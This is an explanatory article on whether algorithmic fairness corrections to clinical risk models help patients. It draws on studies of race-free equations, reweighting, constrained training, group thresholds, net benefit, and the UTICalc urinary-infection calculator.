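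The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations for heart risk also leave out race and can use a zip-code index of deprivation instead. Their developers report good calibration for Black patients. One analysis projected that switching to them would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, with a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults affected. Many of these people may not need the drugs, because the older, race-aware equations overestimated risk in every racial group. To judge whether the switch would be harmful, we would need to estimate how much each person would have gained from treatment, as well as count who loses eligibility.

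Substitutes for race work when researchers know what race stands for and can measure it, as with cystatin C. In the diabetes and family-history studies, adding income and insurance wasn't enough to replace race. In 2024, a US panel of 14 experts objected in general to using race but would allow it where leaving it out would harm people of color, as Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues report in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. For decisions that doctors and patients make together, the panel thought race may be justified if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter and not explained by other available information. The panel also wanted doctors or health systems to tell patients when a model uses their race.

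### The federal rule

US law restricts discrimination through these tools but doesn't ban race as an input. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Ladin and colleagues describe a 2022 revision that extended it to clinical algorithms, but that revision was a proposal. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final rule in May 2024, as 45 CFR 92.210. Under the 2024 text, hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties applied from May 1, 2025. They don't cover a readmission score that uses none of these inputs, or a network that can recognize race from an X-ray but never receives it as an input. The general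 ban on discrimination still covers both. The last three administrations before 2025 each rewrote the Section 1557 regulations, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

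## Whether closing the gap helps patients

A hospital that finds a racial gap in a model's error rates can usually shrink it. Developers can use methods that work before, during or after training, and most of these make the chosen metric more equal. A smaller gap doesn't show that patients benefit, because the gap also shrinks when the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better.

### Three ways to shrink a gap

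*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) tested one method of each kind on models that predict which patients will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction.

The first method reweights the training data. Each record from group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

In the opioid data, 54.1% of all treatment episodes ended in early dropout. The rate was 60.2% for Black patients and 53.0% for White patients. A Black patient's episode that ended in dropout therefore gets a weight of 54.1/60.2 = 0.90, and one that didn't gets 45.9/39.8 = 1.15. The corresponding weights for White patients are 1.02 and 0.98. In the weighted data, both groups drop out at the same rate, so the model is less likely to treat race, or anything associated with it, as a sign of dropout.

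The second method constrains the training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a penalty and minimize

prediction error + λ · R

where R measures how far the model is from meeting a fairness criterion and λ sets how much that matters. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A developer can instead set a limit, such as a gap of at most 2 points, and look for the most accurate model within it. The version that Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to the records behind the remaining gap, and then mixes the models at random. Two identical patients can therefore get different results.

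The third method leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. This suits a hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it. However, the hospital needs to know each patient's race when it makes the decision, so race affects which patients are flagged even if the model never uses it.

### What a smaller gap costs

In the earlier single-threshold example, one group has 800 patients with a 10% risk and 200 with a 40% risk, and another has 500 at each risk level. If the hospital flags only the patients at 40% risk, the model misses 50% of the first group's 160 cases and 20% of the second group's 250.

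To bring the first group's FNR down to 20%, the hospital has to find 48 more cases. It has already flagged everyone at 40% risk, so the new flags must go to patients at 10% risk. Flagging 480 of them would find 48 cases and add 432 false positives. Since all 800 low-risk patients have the same score, the hospital would have to choose the 480 by lottery.

| | First group, before | First group, after | Second group |
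|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 680 | 500 |
| FNR | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 14% | 66% | 40% |
| Flagged patients who have the outcome | 40% | 19% | 40% |
| Net benefit, if the right threshold is 20% | 50 | −10 | 125 |

The FNR gap has closed, but the FPR gap is as wide as before and is now reversed. At a 20% threshold, one true positive is worth four false positives, so the extra flags have a net benefit of 48 − 432/4 = −60, and the first group would be better off with no flags.

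The extra flags are worthwhile only if the benefit of finding one case outweighs the harm of nine false positives. That could be true if a flag leads to a text message reminding the patient about an appointment, but probably not if it leads to a biopsy. If it is true, every patient with a 10% risk should get a flag, including the 500 in the second group, so the hospital should lower the threshold for everyone, which would also close the gap.

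It could instead close the gap by raising the second group's FNR to 50%. About 188 patients with a 40% risk would lose their flags, the model would miss 75 more cases, and nobody in the first group would benefit. More informative inputs could lower the first group's FNR without either drawback.

### Constrained training on hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) ran an early large test of constrained training in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used records of 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million people in a national insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. Their neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They tried six penalties, each at ten strengths, for 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (race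 and ethnicity, sex or age).

The penalties usually made predictions more similar across groups. But with few exceptions, penalties for unequal error rates made the models rank patients less accurately in every group, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. Calibration generally got worse too. Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In one case they helped the group with the worst predictions, raising the AUC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69. However, the test data contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, so the gain could be due to chance.

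Only seven of the 25 combinations involve race, and just three of those, all from Stanford, compare several racial groups. The insurance database had no information on race, and the Boston data had only enough patients to compare White patients with everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty may make the trade-off look larger than a strict limit on the gap would.

A less accurate model might still lead to better decisions. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this for statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They assumed that a statin cuts anyone's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke by 27.5%, and that its burden is the same for everyone. If the right threshold for treatment is a 7.5% risk, the burden must equal the benefit at that risk, or 0.275 × 7.5 = 2.1 percentage points.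 A patient with a 20% risk then gains 5.5 − 2.1 = 3.4 points from treatment, and a patient with a 3% risk loses 1.3.

The researchers compared ordinary training with methods that penalize gaps or concentrate on the worst-served group. Some of these methods improved calibration, and therefore net benefit, for some groups. But once the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for its calibration errors, none of the methods gave any racial group, or either sex, more net benefit than ordinary training. A strong penalty for unequal error rates pushed everyone's predicted risk toward the average, so the model overstated low risks and understated high ones. These calibration errors led to treatment at the wrong risk and caused most of the harm, while the model's poorer ranking of patients by risk caused less.

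### Opioid treatment and heart failure

The opioid study is more recent, and its racial gaps are unusually wide. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues predicted dropout using data from 366,825 outpatient treatment episodes in the United States from 2015 to 2019. A clinic could use the predictions to decide who gets reminders, counseling or help with transport. Before any correction, the FPR was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, depending on the model, and the FNR was 22 to 25 points lower.

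The 7-point difference in dropout rates seems too small to account for such gaps. All four models were weak, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.69, so most predicted risks were probably close to the threshold, where a small difference in scores moves many patients across it. Removing race and the other demographic inputs hardly changed overall performance, and the gaps remained.

| Model | FPR gap before, points | After reweighting | After constrained training | After group thresholds |
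|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

The corrections barely reduced accuracy, measured as the share of correct predictions. It changed by between −0.7 and +1.3 percentage points, and rose in five of the eleven corrected models. The researchers describe a clear trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but for race, their figures show it mainly in a second task, predicting who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. In that task, group thresholds lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while reweighting lowered it very little.

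Accuracy does not show what happened to each group, but the published gaps and ratios are enough to estimate error rates for the logistic regression model.

| | Black patients, before | White patients, before | Both groups, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 18% | 43% | About 40% |
| FPR | 65% | 35% | About 42% |

The gap closed mainly because the model flagged far fewer Black patients. For every 1,000 treatment episodes, Black patients lost roughly 130 correct flags and 90 needless ones. If a flag brings a phone call or a lift to the clinic, the change probably left Black patients worse off. It would help them only if a needless flag did more harm than a correct flag did good, for instance because staff treated flagged patients with suspicion. The researchers report a similar problem with group thresholds, which in some cases raised the false positive rate for both groups.

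The label also makes the false positives hard to interpret. It counted patients as not having dropped out if their clinic expelled them for breaking its rules or if they went to jail. Some of the false positives may therefore have been patients who did lose their treatment.

The racial gap was the largest in only one of the two tasks. In predicting dropout, the racial gap in false-positive rate was larger than the gaps by ethnicity (11 to 19 points), age (7 to 18) and sex (under 3). In predicting who would stay in treatment, the age gap was 33 to 46 points and the racial gap was 13 to 15.

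A study of heart failure illustrates how little one can learn from a ratio about who gained. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, used records of 6,207 patients at University of Florida Health to predict who would die or be readmitted for heart failure within six months. They built separate models for two types of the disease, one in which the heart pumps too weakly and one in which it pumps normally but fills poorly.

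In the second type, Black patients' FNR was 0.78 times White patients', so the model missed a smaller share of their cases. Yeh and colleagues altered the inputs to weaken their association with patients' demographic groups, and the ratio rose to 0.87. In the first type, Hispanic patients' FNR was 1.22 times White patients'. They retrained the model to make its predictions depend less on the patient's group, and the ratio fell to 0.99. They report some loss of AUC, which was already low at about 0.60 to 0.64.

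A ratio of 0.87 could mean a better model or a worse one. Suppose the model first missed 40% of White patients who had the outcome and 31% of Black patients who did. The ratio would rise to about 0.87 if the model missed fewer White patients (36%) or more Black patients (35%). In their account of the results, Yeh and colleagues give the ratios but don't say which group's FNR changed.

The test data for this type contained only about 283 patients, so a few missed cases could noticeably change the ratio. The size of each racial group is also uncertain, because the published shares of non-Hispanic White (53%), non-Hispanic Black (40%) and Hispanic (26%) patients add up to more than 100%.

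### The urinary-infection calculator

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) estimated how a correction would affect patients, not just error rates. They studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test a feverish child under two for a urinary tract infection. About 7% of such children in emergency departments have one. Children this young can't provide a urine sample on demand, so testing them promptly means putting a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable.

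The 2018 version estimated the risk from the child's age, sex and circumcision status, temperature, any other source of fever, and whether the child was Black. It recommended a catheter if the risk was at least 2%. The race term lowered Black children's estimated risk. The 2022 version dropped race and added whether the child had an earlier urinary infection and whether the fever had lasted 48 hours or more.

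Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions on 292 children, 112 of them Black. The racial gap in sensitivity (1 − FNR) fell from 44 to 14 percentage points (p < 0.0001), so the new version was much fairer by the standard of equal opportunity. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while among the other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

To judge the consequences, the researchers built a decision tree, which lays out each choice and everything that might follow from it. The doctor first decides whether to use a catheter. If so, a quick urine test comes back positive or negative, and the doctor decides whether to give antibiotics. The child may or may not have an infection, and the antibiotics may or may not work. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility, a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The expected utility of a decision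 is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

EU = Σ P(outcome | decision) · U(outcome)

The utilities come entirely from medical bills. The researchers assumed $900 for an ordinary emergency visit, $1,300 for one with a catheter, $23.67 for the catheterization and $4 for antibiotics. If an infection persists, the child returns for another $900 visit and gets antibiotics. They squared the difference between each total bill and $1,117.50, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted them from 1. They chose $1,117.50 so that using a catheter and not using one would have equal expected utility in the tree at a 2% risk, the calculator's threshold. Applying this formula to the published costs gives the following scores.

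| What happens | Total bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 0.996 |
| No catheter, infection | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Catheter, no infection, no antibiotics | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| Catheter, no infection, antibiotics | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics work | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, infection, no antibiotics | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Catheter, infection, antibiotics fail | $2,232 | 0 |

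Average expected utility was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Under both versions, expected utility was slightly higher for Black children than for other children. This gap shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but that change could also be chance (published p = 0.44). Anderson and colleagues conclude that the revision made the predictions fairer but not the outcomes.

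The paper is right that equal error rates don't guarantee equal outcomes, but its utility scores are a poor measure of what happens to a child. A healthy child who has an unnecessary catheter scores slightly higher than one whom the doctor leaves alone. The scores leave out pain and kidney damage from an untreated infection. Most children have no infection, and for them every path scores between 0.996 and 1, so changing who gets a catheter could hardly change the average score, however much it affected the children.

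The p-values are also doubtful. The change in the racial difference in expected utility, 0.0083, is about three times its published standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.002. The fall in the sensitivity gap is only twice its standard deviation, which would normally give about 0.05. These figures are stronger evidence for a change in expected utility than for a change in sensitivity, but the study reports the reverse.

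Several assumptions add to the uncertainty. The decision tree takes the chance of infection from the calculator, so a version that underestimates a child's risk also underestimates the harm of missing the infection, although recalibrating the predictions made little difference to the average. The researchers assumed that antibiotics fail in 10% of infections, a figure from a study of a different, abdominal infection. They also removed the option of giving antibiotics without a test, because with these costs it would always have been the preferred option. And since the new version added two inputs as well as dropping race, the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race.

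### When unequal thresholds can be right

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion about statins to cases where the label is equally accurate in every group and the hospital can freely choose its threshold. Care-management programs often meet neither condition, because their labels can understate some patients' needs and they have too few places to choose a threshold freely.

In the worked example, the extra flags did more harm than good because the 800 low-scoring patients had a 10% risk. Suppose doctors had diagnosed only 40% of the cases among these patients, whose true risk was therefore 25%. The 480 extra flags would then find 120 cases and produce 360 false positives, for a net benefit of 120 − 360/4 = 30. An auditor who relied on the recorded diagnoses would still calculate a loss of 60.

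Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues suggest judging a model by the net benefit to the group that gains least (*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, 2024). A hospital with enough places can raise both that group's net benefit and the total by using the best model for each group, but the two aims can conflict when places are short.

Suppose a hospital has 200 places and two groups of equal size. Each group has 200 candidates, whose risk is 35% in the first group and 40% in the second. At a 20% risk threshold, each place given to the first group brings a net benefit of 0.35 − 0.65/4 = 0.19, and each place given to the second brings 0.40 − 0.60/4 = 0.25.

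| Places for the 35% group | Places for the 40% group | Net benefit, 35% group | Net benefit, 40% group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 150 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 43.8 |
| 150 | 50 | 28.1 | 12.5 | 40.6 |

A single cutoff gives every place to the second group. Splitting the places equally lowers the total benefit by about an eighth but raises the first group's benefit from zero to 18.8. The option in the last row is worse than an equal split, both in total benefit and in the benefit to whichever group gains less. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose removing such options and plotting the rest, so that a hospital can see how much total benefit it would give up for a more even division. The calculation can't determine how large a loss is acceptable.

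If the records also understate the first group's illness, moving places to that group may not reduce the total benefit. With a true risk of 45%, each place there would bring a benefit of 0.31, more than in the other group, so the move would raise the total, even though a hospital that looked only at measured accuracy would see a loss.

Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, warn that biased decisions can feed back into health care and reinforce existing inequalities. A patient whom the model doesn't flag may get no nurse and no new diagnosis, so next year's records again show little sign of need. Giving that patient a place in the program could improve both their care and the data.

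These arguments support giving more places to an underserved group, but they don't show that equal error rates are the right target. If the label is wrong, so are the error rates calculated from it, and a better label addresses the cause. It also matters which group the model serves worse. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) argues that differences in performance don't all have the same ethical weight. In the opioid and readmission models, Black patients had the lower false negative rate, so equalizing it could take help away from them.

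A hospital can also respond without adjusting the model. *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes two alternatives: having a person check that each group is treated fairly, or no longer using the algorithm. Human review doesn't guarantee fair treatment, since doctors corrected little of the racial gap in the care program that used predicted costs. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah write in a policy brief that abandoning a model may be appropriate if it doesn't promote health equity. Whether abandoning a model helps patients depends on what replaces it, because doctors' unaided choices can also differ by race.

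### Measuring outcomes after a correction

These studies compared predictions on stored records or calculated expected outcomes. None followed patients after a hospital changed its model. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues call for trials in clinics, because staff may ignore a flag or have no help to offer. In either case, patients would not benefit even if the correction fully closed the gap.

After the 2014 change to kidney waiting times, the racial gap in joining the transplant list narrowed, but fewer patients in every group joined. A smaller gap therefore isn't enough to show that patients benefited. The change was to an allocation rule, not a prediction model, and joining the list is only a step toward better health.

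A trial could randomly assign patients to the old or the corrected model and compare their outcomes. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 13% to 11% would take about 4,100 patients in each arm. Showing that the benefit differs by 2 percentage points between two equally large racial groups would take about four times as many. But most of those patients would get the same decision from both models, so their outcomes would provide little information about the effect of the correction.

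A more efficient trial would enroll only patients for whom the two models give different recommendations, as the two versions of UTICalc did for 77 of the 292 children. Researchers could randomly choose which version to follow for each such child, test all of the children for infection later by a less invasive method, and count the missed infections and unnecessary catheters in each racial group.
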